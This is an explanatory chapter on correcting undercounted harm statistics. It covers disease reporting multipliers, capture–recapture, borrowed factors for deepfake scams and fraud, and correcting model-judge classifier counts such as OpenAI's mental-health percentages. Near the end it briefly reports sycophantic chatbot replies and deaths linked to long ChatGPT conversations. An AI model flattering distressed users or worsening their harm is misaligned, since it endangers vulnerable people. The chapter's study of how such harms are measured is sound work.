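Correction factors can differ so much between diseases, even within one country's health system, that an average would be wrong for almost all of them. In *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011*, van Lier, McDonald and colleagues (2016) took factors from published studies and surveillance data. They used 1 for listeriosis, meaning no correction, and 1.05 for invasive meningococcal disease, which is hard to overlook. The factor was 18 for salmonellosis, 22 to 25 for whooping cough depending on the patient's age, and 35 for one dangerous strain of *E. coli*.

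Individual factors can also be very uncertain. In *The Pathogen- and Incidence-Based DALY Approach*, Mangen, Plass and colleagues (2013) gave 19.8 as the most likely multiplier for *Salmonella* in the Netherlands, with a range of 4.4 to 64.8. The range was this wide even though the researchers who derived the multiplier had combined a Dutch population study of stomach infections with infection rates among Swedish travellers. Kretzschmar and colleagues admit that for most diseases they had only rough estimates of the ratio of reported to unreported cases.

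The comparison assumes that the people surveyed resemble the population and that the survey and the record count the same thing. The second assumption can fail with blood tests, because they also detect antibodies in people who were infected but never felt ill. Dividing infections by recorded illnesses then gives a factor that is too high for illnesses.

Surveys about AI would often undercount harms, since people can't report a harm they don't know about. But surveys can exaggerate rare harms. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 chatbot users say that a chatbot's advice injured them. If one respondent in 1,000 misreads the question or wrongly blames the chatbot, about ten of those 20 reports are mistaken, and the multiplier is twice as large as it should be.

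### Capture–recapture

Without a survey, an estimator may still have two incomplete lists of the same cases. Capture–recapture infers the number missing from both by looking at how much they overlap. The name comes from counts of wild animals, in which biologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the lists hold n₁ and n₂ cases and share m of them, the estimated total is

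N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one list has 60 cases, another has 80, and 40 appear on both. The second list includes 40 of the first list's 60 cases, or two thirds. If its 80 cases are also two thirds of all cases, the total is 120. The two lists together contain 60 + 80 − 40 = 100 different cases, so 20 are missing from both. The multiplier is 2 for the first list and 1.2 for the combined list. A standard formula for the sampling error gives a range of about 105 to 135 for the total.

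The reasoning fails if the lists are not independent, meaning that a case on one list is more or less likely than other cases to be on the other. This is a serious problem for AI incident databases, which draw on the same news coverage. Suppose there are 1,200 cases and journalists have covered 120. Two databases independently pick up 60 and 80 of the covered cases, with 40 in common. The formula again gives 120, which is the correct number of cases in the news. The other 1,080 do not affect the estimate because neither database could have found them. In practice the estimate would probably be lower still, since a prominent story is likely to reach both databases. If that raised the overlap to 50, the formula would give 96.

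Missed matches have the opposite effect. If the analyst recognises only 30 of the 40 shared cases, the estimate rises from 120 to 160. AI incidents are hard to match because some entries combine several incidents and definitions differ. The two errors could cancel out, but analysts can't rely on that.

Capture–recapture is more convincing when different people compile the lists in different ways. Shankar and colleagues mention an earlier study of dengue in Puerto Rico that compared ordinary surveillance with reports from hospitals' infection control nurses. The nurses later stopped reporting, which is one reason Shankar and colleagues needed a new estimate. Williams and colleagues cite another study, which found that death records in Arizona understated Valley fever deaths by a factor of 2 to 7. Their own chain gave about 900 deaths nationwide, 4.7 times the 192 death records that mentioned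 the disease. The two methods broadly agree, although the Arizona study covers only one state.

More elaborate models are designed to allow for dependence between lists, but their estimates vary with their assumptions. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) compares six estimates of how many US military personnel deployed in the 1991 Gulf War developed ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The estimates ranged from 40 to 53, a fairly small spread, but one due entirely to the choice of model.

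Estimating the number of victims from the number of incidents may also require a separate step. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) sets out a model that uses data on which reporting systems caught each fatal incident, and how many people died in it, to estimate both the number of incidents that every system missed and the deaths in them. An AI estimate would need something similar, since an incident with many victims is presumably more likely to attract attention. If so, assuming that missing incidents have the same average number of victims as recorded ones would overstate the harm.

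Nobody seems to have published an application of capture–recapture to AI incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection, and gives their sizes in May 2024 as 657 and 905 entries. If 500 incidents had appeared in both, the formula would give a total of about 1,190, and if 300 had, about 1,980. But both databases depend on voluntary submissions, and AIAAIC also accepts controversies in which nobody came to harm. A better pair might be a news-based database and a set of complaints to a regulator, since a victim can complain without any journalist hearing of it. Until somebody tries this, the overlap between two news-based databases can at most suggest a minimum total, and only after their entries have been carefully matched.

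### Factors that are simply assumed

Estimators often have no sample, measured stages, survey or second list to work from, so they choose a multiplier, usually after looking at what others have used. *The economic burden of dengue fever in the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (Akbar, Assiri and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 15,369 confirmed cases between 2013 and 2017 had cost about $184 million. It assumed three real cases for every reported one and multiplied by 3 to get $551 million, so two thirds of the final figure comes from that assumption.

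They took the 3 from the bottom of the range in studies from South-East Asia and Latin America and describe it as conservative, which it probably is for the number of cases. The other studies they discuss used 3.8 for Malaysia, 7.8 to 9.1 for Thailand, Cambodia and the wider region, and 10 for Puerto Rico.

It is less clear that 3 is conservative for costs. Working years lost through early death made up between 63% and 84% of the total each year, so multiplying the whole cost by 3 assumes that two dengue deaths went unreported for every one in the figures. Deaths are harder to miss than mild fevers. Shankar and colleagues report that closer surveillance in Puerto Rico found a death rate only two to three times the one recorded before, while their own multipliers for outpatients ranged from 21 to 115. The Saudi deaths were uncertain even before the multiplication, because the national data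 did not show which patients had died. Akbar and colleagues inferred the deaths from a sample of 717 patients, five of whom had died.

A more defensible calculation would use one factor for deaths and a larger one for milder cases. These factors may also not suit Saudi Arabia, because each reflects the doctors, laboratories and reporting rules of the place it came from. Akbar and colleagues published the costs before and after the multiplication, so a reader who distrusts the factor of 3 can substitute another. The five-year cost would be about $700 million with Malaysia's factor and $1.8 billion with Puerto Rico's.

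## Checking whether a multiplier from elsewhere can be reused

The Saudi dengue researchers borrowed their factor of 3 from other countries. Estimates of AI harm usually rely on borrowed factors too, because few people have measured how many AI harms go unreported. Borrowing works only if cases reach the record about as often in the new setting as in the old one. If the borrowed multiplier is m and the correct one is M, then

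estimate ÷ true total = m ÷ M

Using a factor of 20 where 5 is correct makes the total four times too high, even if the starting count is accurate. The *multiplicative error* is estimate ÷ truth or truth ÷ estimate, whichever is larger, so an error of 4× can mean the estimate is four times too high or four times too low.

The estimator doesn't know M, or she would have no need to borrow. But she can compare the two settings on the things that affect reporting:

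- Kind of event: does the factor describe the same event as the starting count, or a related one, such as infections instead of illnesses?
- Severity: are the cases about equally serious?
- Population: do the people affected have similar access to doctors, police or journalists, and similar reasons to use them?
- Period: has reporting changed since somebody measured the factor?
- Reporting channel: does the factor describe the share of cases that reach this particular record, or the share that reach any record at all?

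A factor can still be used despite a mismatch if the estimator can tell which way the mismatch pushes the total and roughly how far, because she can then adjust for it. The worst mismatches are those nobody has checked for, since they go uncorrected.

### A standard factor for malnutrition

Programmes that treat severely malnourished children have to order supplies in advance, so they need to predict how many children they will treat in a year. A survey shows only how many are malnourished at the time. It misses those who become malnourished later, many of whom recover or die within weeks. Bulti, Briend and colleagues (2017), in *Improving estimates of the burden of severe acute malnutrition*, give the usual formula for the prediction:

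L = C × N × P × (1 + K)

- L is the caseload, the number of children the programme will treat.
- C is coverage, the share of malnourished children whom the programme reaches.
- N is the number of children aged 6 to 59 months in the area.
- P is the share of them who are malnourished at the time of the survey.
- K is the expected number of new cases for each case present at the start. It equals the length of the planning period divided by the average length of an episode.

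The multiplier here is 1 + K. It corrects for cases that arise after the survey, not for cases that nobody reports, but reusing it in another place carries the same risk. Two cohort studies had put the average untreated episode at 7.5 months, so K for a one-year plan is 12 ÷ 7.5 = 1.6. Governments, United Nations agencies and charities used 1.6 everywhere because they had no other evidence.

In northern Nigeria, the programme's own records later showed how badly this worked:

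| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the programme area (N) | 3,550,827 | 4,281,700 |
| Malnourished at the time of the survey (P) | 1.60% | 2.01% |
| Coverage (C) | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Predicted caseload with K = 1.6 | 54,063 | 81,897 |
| Observed caseload | 320,047 | 398,676 |
| K that fits the observed caseload | 14.39 | 11.66 |

The predictions were too low by a factor of 5.9 in 2014 and 4.9 in 2015. Bulti and colleagues warn that underestimates can leave a programme without supplies and force it to close temporarily.

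If the Nigerian values of K are right, an average episode lasts 25 to 31 days instead of 7.5 months, which may be too short. Bulti and colleagues calculated K by dividing the observed caseload by C × N × P and subtracting 1, so any error in those three numbers affects K. They had only one coverage survey, from early 2014, and used it for both years. Some children crossed the border from Niger for treatment, and in three of the 114 districts some families registered at more than one site, although the researchers think both effects were small. The malnutrition survey was a larger source of uncertainty, with a range of 0.50% to 2.71% for 2014. Given the uncertainty in both surveys, K for that year could be anywhere from 6.6 to 30, which is at least four times the standard value.

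A neighbouring country's factor might not have been much better. Other studies collected by Bulti and colleagues found factors of 2.1 to 2.5 in Mali, 4.3 to 11.8 in Niger and 7.3 to 17 in Burkina Faso, three countries that border one another. Some of this variation arises because the studies used different methods and sometimes different definitions of malnutrition.

A factor from the same programme one year earlier did much better. With K from 2014 and the population and survey results for 2015, the formula predicts 484,766 cases, 21.6% too many. The reported errors are about 10% when the average of the two years' K values is used, but this is an easier test because that average is calculated partly from the caseloads it is used to predict.

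### Five sets of factors for *Salmonella*

Sweden controls *Salmonella* unusually strictly, from animal feed to the shop. Wahlström, Sternberg Lewerin and colleagues (2014), in *Estimation of the Expected Change in Domestic Human Salmonella Cases in Sweden*, asked how many more cases the country would have recorded in 2010 with Danish or Dutch controls. They could not simply compare official counts, because patients in the three countries differ in how readily they see a doctor and the surveillance systems differ in how many cases they catch. So they took correction factors from five sources:

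| Source | Sweden | Denmark | Netherlands | Netherlands ÷ Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | 134 | 289 | 1,064 | 7.9 |
| Swedish travellers, 1997–2003 | 1 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Swedish travellers, 2005–2009 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 26.3 | 52.6 |
| Chain of stages | 10 | 17 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Expert opinion (a chain for Sweden) | 6.7 | 10 | 16.6 | 2.5 |

Sweden recorded 3,609 cases in 2010. Multiplying that by the factor from the chain of stages gives about 36,000 illnesses, and multiplying it by the factor of 134 from blood tests gives about 484,000 infections. Both estimates could be right, but using the blood-test factor to estimate illnesses would give a number about 13 times too high.

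The older traveller study compared how often Swedes came home ill from each country with the number of cases that country reported, and expressed the results relative to Norway, which was set at 1. Travel data cannot show the risk to Swedes at home, so Wahlström and colleagues gave Sweden the same value as Norway. These factors are useful for comparing countries, but multiplying Dutch cases by 7.7 would give the true number only if Norway recorded every case.

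Even one input from the wrong place can distort a multiplier. The later traveller study used Finland's infection rate for Sweden and got a factor of 0.5, which would mean that Sweden records twice as many cases as occur. When Wahlström and colleagues used the factors from this study, they got 68,074 recorded cases in Sweden under Dutch controls, which they rejected as unrealistic.

The last two sources had the opposite problem. They implied that Sweden would have recorded only 2,585 or 3,452 cases under Dutch controls, fewer than it did under its own much stricter ones. Wahlström and colleagues rejected these results too, because the blood tests suggested that people in the Netherlands were exposed to about three times as much *Salmonella* as people in Sweden. The problem with the factors of 10 and 20 becomes visible only when they are used together.

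The sources' estimates for Denmark were much closer together. Without the later traveller study, they ranged from 1.5 to 2.2 times the Swedish factor. So an estimator who had tried only Denmark would have trusted the method too much.

The chain of stages may also have had a mismatch in severity, because its surveys did not separate bacterial stomach infections from viral ones, which are milder and shorter. People with a mild illness are less likely to see a doctor, so including viral infections may have made the multipliers for *Salmonella* too high.

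### Mild side effects and deaths

Severity matters even more for vaccine side effects, because these range from a sore arm to death. Health authorities collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. Few people bother to report a sore arm, which they were told to expect and which soon passes. A doctor whose patient collapses minutes after an injection is much more likely to file a report.

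Suppose the register records 1 in 100 mild rashes but 2 in 3 deaths. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is the same as for Valley fever, where severe cases needed a much smaller multiplier than mild ones. The correct multiplier is 100 for rashes and 1.5 for deaths, so if the register holds 30 deaths, the corrected total is 45. Someone who has read that only 1% of side effects get reported might multiply by 100 instead and get 3,000 deaths, which is 67 times too high. Using an average for all side effects wouldn't help, because mild reactions are so much more common than deaths that the average would be close to 100.

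Such a calculation can also go wrong because a register of this kind contains events that happened after a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused them. Among millions of vaccinated elderly people, some will die within the week by coincidence. If 20 of the 30 deaths were coincidences, the multiplier should apply only to the other 10, which gives about 15 deaths caused by the vaccine instead of 45.

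### Deepfake investment scams

The estimate of deepfake scams in the first section used a multiplier of about 20, borrowed from surveys in which 4.8% of fraud victims had complained. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many US residents lose money each year to online investment scams that involve deepfakes. Nobody counts these, so they began with complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. About 42,000 of the 2024 complaints and 62,000 of the 2025 complaints concerned cryptocurrency scams of a type that the FBI associates with AI-generated media.

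Multiplying by 20 gives the 850,000 victims already mentioned for 2024 and 1.24 million for 2025. Both totals are proportional to the multiplier, but the growth of about a half between the two years does not depend on it, because the multiplier cancels out as long as victims were equally likely to complain in both years.

**Kind of event.** The starting count covers cryptocurrency investment scams, and nobody knows how many of them used a deepfake. In 2025 the FBI reported for the first time how many complaints mentioned AI. About 4,400 investment-fraud complaints did, with losses of $632 million. Multiplying the number of complaints by 20 gives about 90,000 victims, one fourteenth of the total from the cryptocurrency count for the same year.

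Neither starting count fits the question well. The 62,000 would be right only if every scam of this type used a deepfake. The 4,400 leaves out victims who never realised that a face or voice was synthetic. It may also include scams without any deepfake, such as a worthless trading program sold as AI-powered. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken action against companies for false claims about how much money their AI products could make for customers.

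**Reporting channel.** The 4.8% is the share of victims who complained to a Better Business Bureau or any government body, and IC3 is only one of those bodies. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, lists IC3 as one contributor to a complaint database that draws on nearly 180 sources. If half of the victims who complained went to IC3, its reporting fraction would be 2.4% and the multiplier about 42.

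**Severity.** Losses in the 2025 cryptocurrency complaints averaged about $117,000. Most fraud losses are far smaller. Among people aged 80 and over who reported a loss to the FTC that year, the median was $2,000, according to the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud*, and younger adults' median losses were lower still. The average and the median aren't directly comparable, because a few large losses can pull an average far above a median. But people who lose their savings are probably more likely to complain than people who lose $50 on a fake product, which would make a multiplier of 20 too high.

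**Period.** The last of the surveys took place in 2017, before today's deepfakes and before cryptocurrency scams reached anything like their present scale. The National Law Review also reports that the FBI contacted 10,143 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams in a recent twelve-month period, and 77% had not known they were being cheated. People can't complain about a scam they haven't noticed, which suggests a multiplier above 20. However, the FBI seems to have looked for scams still under way, so the share of all victims who never find out is probably well below 77%.

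The populations match better, since the surveys and most of the complaints concern US consumers. The other mismatches change the total in different directions, and we don't know which is largest.

*The Scam Economy* (2026), by the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, uses another multiplier, 7.1. This is based on a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics in which about 14% of financial fraud victims reported the fraud to law enforcement. The federation calls 7.1 the conservative choice and notes that other studies imply factors of 20 to 25. It applied 7.1 to the losses reported in all 22,364 complaints to IC3 in 2025 that mentioned AI, including complaints about crimes other than financial fraud, which raised the total from $893 million to $6.3 billion.

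In one survey, 14% of victims went to law enforcement, but in the other only 4.8% went to a Better Business Bureau or any government body, a broader category that should have the larger share. The surveys presumably counted different frauds or asked about them differently. Until someone explains the difference, we have little reason to prefer either multiplier for deepfake scams.

The two starting counts and two multipliers give four totals for the number of victims in 2025:

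| Starting count | × 7.1 | × 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,400 investment complaints that mention AI | 31,000 | 88,000 |
| 62,000 cryptocurrency investment complaints | 440,000 | 1,240,000 |

The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest. The choice of starting count accounts for a factor of 14 and the choice of multiplier for a factor of 2.8, so better evidence about how many of these scams use deepfakes would narrow the range more than another survey of how many victims complain.

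Incident databases cannot narrow the range. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, but a language model's estimate of the number of victims in those entries ranged from 23 to 970,166. The researchers also declined to say whether the danger per scam attempt was rising or falling.

### The FTC's low and high totals

The FTC accounts for uncertainty about how much fraud goes unreported by publishing two estimates of the total cost. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) describes its latest annual report on older consumers, released in October 2026. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, but the FTC thinks the real figure was between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, which implies multipliers of about 4.4 and 40. For consumers of all ages, the FTC's high estimate for 2024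 was $195.9 billion, about 16 times the reported losses.

The gap between the two totals comes from different ways of estimating how much fraud goes unreported. The unmeasured reporting rate for large losses can by itself change the total threefold. According to IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025*, losses of $100,000 or more made up only 6% of older adults' loss reports but 70% of the money, or about $2.1 billion. If we multiply all reported losses by 20, the total is $60 billion. If we assume instead that victims report every loss of $100,000 or more and multiply only the other $0.9 billion, the total is about $20 billion. This is not the FTC's own calculation, and some people who lose six-figure sums surely don't report them.

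The Consumer Federation of America's $6.3 billion estimate has the same problem. It multiplies reported losses by a factor that describes the number of victims, which assumes that victims who didn't complain lost as much, on average, as those who did.

The $3 billion also leaves out losses by older people whose fraud reports didn't give their age. There must be many of them, since only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 gave the victim's age. A multiplier based only on how often victims complain would not correct for this.

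These totals cover fraud of every kind, so none of them can be used as an estimate of AI-assisted fraud. IBTimes UK notes that the FTC's figures do not show how much AI contributed.

### When the mix of victims changes

A multiplier can become wrong even if nobody's reporting habits change. Suppose a scam has 2,000 victims, half from a group that reports 10% of cases and half from a group that reports 2%. The record then holds 100 + 20 = 120 cases, so the correct multiplier is 2,000 ÷ 120, or about 16.7.

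The next year there are again 2,000 victims, but 90% of them belong to the group that seldom reports. That group files 36 reports and the other files 20, so the record holds 56 cases. Multiplying by 16.7 gives 933 victims, less than half the true number. The problem would also appear to have shrunk by more than half, although the number of victims had not changed. If 90% of the victims had instead belonged to the group that reports more often, the record would hold 184 cases and the same multiplier would give 3,067 victims.

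In general, when a share w₁ of victims reports at rate r₁ and a share w₂ at rate r₂,

multiplier = 1 ÷ (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)

The multiplier depends on each group's share of victims as well as its reporting rate, so it holds only while the shares stay the same. For AI harms, the shares seem likely to change because the systems keep reaching new users. They could also change without new users. As synthetic voices improve, more victims will fail to notice them and so move into a group that almost never reports AI involvement.

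Correcting each group separately fixes this. In the second year, 20 ÷ 0.10 gives 200 victims and 36 ÷ 0.02 gives 1,800, which add up to the right total. This requires knowing each group's reporting rate and which group each report came from. The second can be harder to find out, as the missing ages in the FTC's data show.

### Whether a rough factor is better than none

If readers are going to treat the published number as a total, it is better to give them a rough correction than only the raw count, even though the correction could be wrong in all these ways. The usual argument is that publishing the raw count amounts to using a multiplier of 1, which assumes that every case was recorded and is almost certainly wrong too.

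The malnutrition figures support this reply. The standard factor for Nigeria was badly wrong and left the 2014 prediction too low by 5.9×, but with no correction the prediction would have been about 20,800 children, too low by 15×.

A borrowed multiplier m gives a smaller multiplicative error than the raw count whenever the true multiplier M is greater than the square root of m. A factor of 20 is an improvement if M is above about 4.5, and a factor of 7.1 is an improvement if M is above about 2.7. M is probably well above these thresholds for many AI harms, because so few of them are recorded, but it might not be for fatal crashes of self-driving cars.

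The test is stricter if the difference between the estimate and the truth matters most, as it might for someone setting aside money for claims. Then M must exceed (m + 1) ÷ 2, which is 10.5 for a factor of 20. Suppose the record holds 100 cases and the true total is 800. Multiplying by 20 gives 2,000, which is 2.5 times the true total, while the raw count is one-eighth of it. But the multiplied figure is off by 1,200 cases, and the raw count by only 700.

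Both tests assume that the starting count contains only the right kind of event. If it contains many others, a multiplier can make a fairly accurate count much less accurate. Suppose 90,000 people actually lost money to deepfake investment scams in 2025. The raw count of 62,000 cryptocurrency complaints includes many scams without deepfakes and leaves out most victims, but these two errors would nearly cancel, so the count would be too low by a factor of only about 1.5. Multiplying it by 20 would correct for the missing victims but not for the scams without deepfakes, and the resulting total would be about 14 times the true number.

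Applying the same rough factor to every harm also doesn't help rank them. Suppose the record contains 300 cases of one harm and 100 of another. Multiplying both by 20 still leaves the first three times as large as the second. If the true multipliers are 2 and 50, the totals are 600 and 5,000, so the second harm is actually more than eight times as large as the first.

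## Correcting for mistakes by the classifier that does the counting

A developer that keeps its users' conversations can count failures without waiting for anyone to report them. People can't read hundreds of millions of conversations, so the developer runs a *classifier*, a program that labels each conversation by whether it has some property, such as a dangerous answer. Many classifiers are now language models that follow written instructions, and researchers call these *model judges*. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a model judge at the image-sharing site Pinterest that labels over a million items a day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks the site's rules.

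A count of this kind needs no reporting fraction, but it includes the classifier's mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. *Prevalence* is the share of all conversations that actually have the property. Prevalence is the quantity to be estimated, but the count gives only the share of conversations that the classifier flagged.

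### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 0.05% of conversations contain a dangerous answer, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. A million conversations then divide up like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,500 | 999,500 |
| Total | about 1,400 | about 998,600 | 1,000,000 |

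The classifier flags 0.14% of conversations as dangerous, nearly three times the true share, and only about 29% of its flags are right. It wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, but there are about 2,000 harmless conversations for every dangerous one, so it produces about two false flags for each dangerous conversation.

Missed cases distort the count much less than false positives do. Missing every dangerous conversation would lower the count by only 500, whereas false positives can come from any of the 999,500 harmless ones. Dobi and colleagues therefore adjust their model's instructions mainly to reduce false positives. False positives were also the problem with Amazon's scan of its training data.

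When a behaviour is common, the classifier can undercount it instead. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. It overstates a system's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. For the classifier in the table, false positives and false negatives cancel out at a prevalence of about 0.5%, ten times the prevalence in the example.

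### The correction and its weak point

The flagged conversations are the true cases that the classifier catches plus the non-cases that it wrongly flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the prevalence gives the standard correction:

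true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The top of the fraction removes the expected false positives, and the bottom mainly makes up for the missed cases. In the example it recovers the right answer:

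(0.0014 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0004 ÷ 0.799 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

This works because we know the exact specificity. An estimator who has it slightly wrong gets a very different result from the same 0.14%:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.11% |
| 99.9% (correct) | 0.05% |
| 99.87% | 0.01% |
| 99.85% | −0.01% |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in the specificity more than doubles the estimate. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. Assuming a sensitivity of 60% instead of 80% gives an estimate of about 0.067%, a third too high.

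The formula produces a negative prevalence, which is impossible, whenever the flagged share is below the assumed false positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. Analysts often replace negative results with zero. In simulated antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that this made the estimates too high on average when the true prevalence was 5% or less and the specificity 95% or less. This bias arises because the replacement raises the lowest estimates without lowering the highest ones.

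To measure specificity, people label a set of conversations by hand and count how many of the harmless ones the classifier flags. The set has to be large. Among 10,000 harmless conversations, the classifier in the example would wrongly flag about 10, but by chance the number could be 4 or 16. The corrected prevalence could then be anywhere from below zero to 0.13%. With 100,000 harmless conversations, the range narrows to between 0.025% and 0.075%. If a test on only 1,000 harmless conversations found no mistakes, the false positive rate could still be 0.3%, about twice the flagged share, so every flag could still be false.

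Dobi and colleagues therefore use most of their human reviews to check items that do not break the rules. They normally publish the uncorrected share, but apply the formula once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of that share. In the example, the false positive rate is seven tenths of the uncorrected share.

### OpenAI's mental-health percentages

In October 2025 OpenAI published three estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of certain mental-health problems:

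| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users is based only on explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

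OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, and looked for the signs in real conversations. It calls the results an initial analysis and warns that the estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. It also says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At a specificity of 99.9%, the test would wrongly flag about ten healthy people for each sick person.

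Outsiders cannot apply the formula because OpenAI's announcement gives no sensitivity, specificity or sample size, and does not make clear whether the company had already corrected the percentages. It does report that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether a user was in distress.

Readers can only see how much the figure might depend on the classifier's accuracy. If 0.15% were the raw flagged share, and the classifier were as good as the one in the worked example, the true figure would be about 0.06%. If the classifier instead made no false flags but missed half of the real cases, the true figure would be 0.30%. Mengesha and colleagues based their estimate of self-harm conversations on the 0.15%, so their estimate has this uncertainty too.

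The classifier may well miss some cases. In a May 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that signs of risk can be "subtle, spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations." The 0.15% figure also excludes, by definition, users who only hint at suicidal plans.

An estimate of the share of users affected is especially sensitive to false positives if one flagged message is enough to count a user, because a very low error rate per message does not guarantee a low one per user. As an invented example, suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000 and a user sends 100 harmless messages a week. That user has about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged each week, which is two thirds of the reported 0.15%.

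### From percentages to headlines

Journalists converted the shares into numbers of people by multiplying them by ChatGPT's weekly user count. The Decoder used 800 million users and got 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) used 900 million and got over 1.35 million for suicidal planning or intent. NPR's estimate is higher only because it applied the same October 2025 share to a larger user count, which it cited in August 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the share had changed by then.

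Other reports changed the unit or added groups together. heise online's *ChatGPT* described the 0.15% as a share of conversations but multiplied it by the number of users to get 1.2 million conversations. The numbers of users and conversations would match only if each user had exactly one conversation a week. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* repeats an estimate by Wired that 2.4 million people may be expressing suicidal thoughts or putting the chatbot ahead of other people, work or school. That estimate adds the 0.15% for suicide to the 0.15% for emotional attachment, but OpenAI says that the groups overlap. If we accept the percentages, the number of people in at least one group could be from 1.2 to 2.4 million.

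The weekly figures also cannot be added up to count the people affected in a year, because someone in distress one week may well be in distress the next. Multiplying 1.2 million by 52 would give 62 million, but would count that person each time.

All these numbers measure the distress users express to a chatbot, not the harm the chatbot causes. The percentages count a user whether ChatGPT's reply helped, made no difference or made things worse. OpenAI measured the replies separately and estimated that its updates had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. The 0.15% could have stayed the same despite that improvement, so we cannot use it to estimate how much harm the replies do.

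Reported deaths are a more direct measure of harm. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in a single year, but cautions that these links alone don't show that the chatbot caused any of the deaths.

### Judges that miss most of the problems

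Sometimes no correction can make the count accurate. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's chatbot for ordering food and drinks. Human reviewers read every transcript from a set of test conversations and compared their findings with those of the automated quality check. In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems the reviewers had found. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, although the reviewers had confirmed 23 separate defects in them.

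In the second batch, the flagged share and the measured sensitivity were both zero. If the specificity was 100%, the correction becomes 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Finding none of 23 defects is consistent with a true sensitivity of up to about 14%, but multiplying a count of zero by a larger correction factor still gives zero.

The language model had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check failed none of them. The software ignored these notes and failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The study is small and covers one company's product, so the 22% and 0% are poor guides to how other judges perform. But it shows that a failure rate of zero can result from how the software handles the model's output.

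### Error rates from other conversations

The denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is a standard measure of a classifier's quality called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags cases and non-cases at the same rate. When J is small, the formula divides by a small number, so it magnifies errors in the inputs.

This makes it risky to reuse error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes two model judges that marked exam answers by two other language models. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. When Fiedler corrected the scores of both answering models with error rates measured on just one of them, a comparison in biology favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

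Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about reuse. They show that the correction remains valid for a different mix of answers as long as the judge's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is really correct. This condition failed in Fiedler's biology results. A developer who wants to know whether an update made a chatbot safer should therefore measure the classifier's error rates again on the new version, because the new version may word its failures in ways that make them easier or harder for the classifier to detect.

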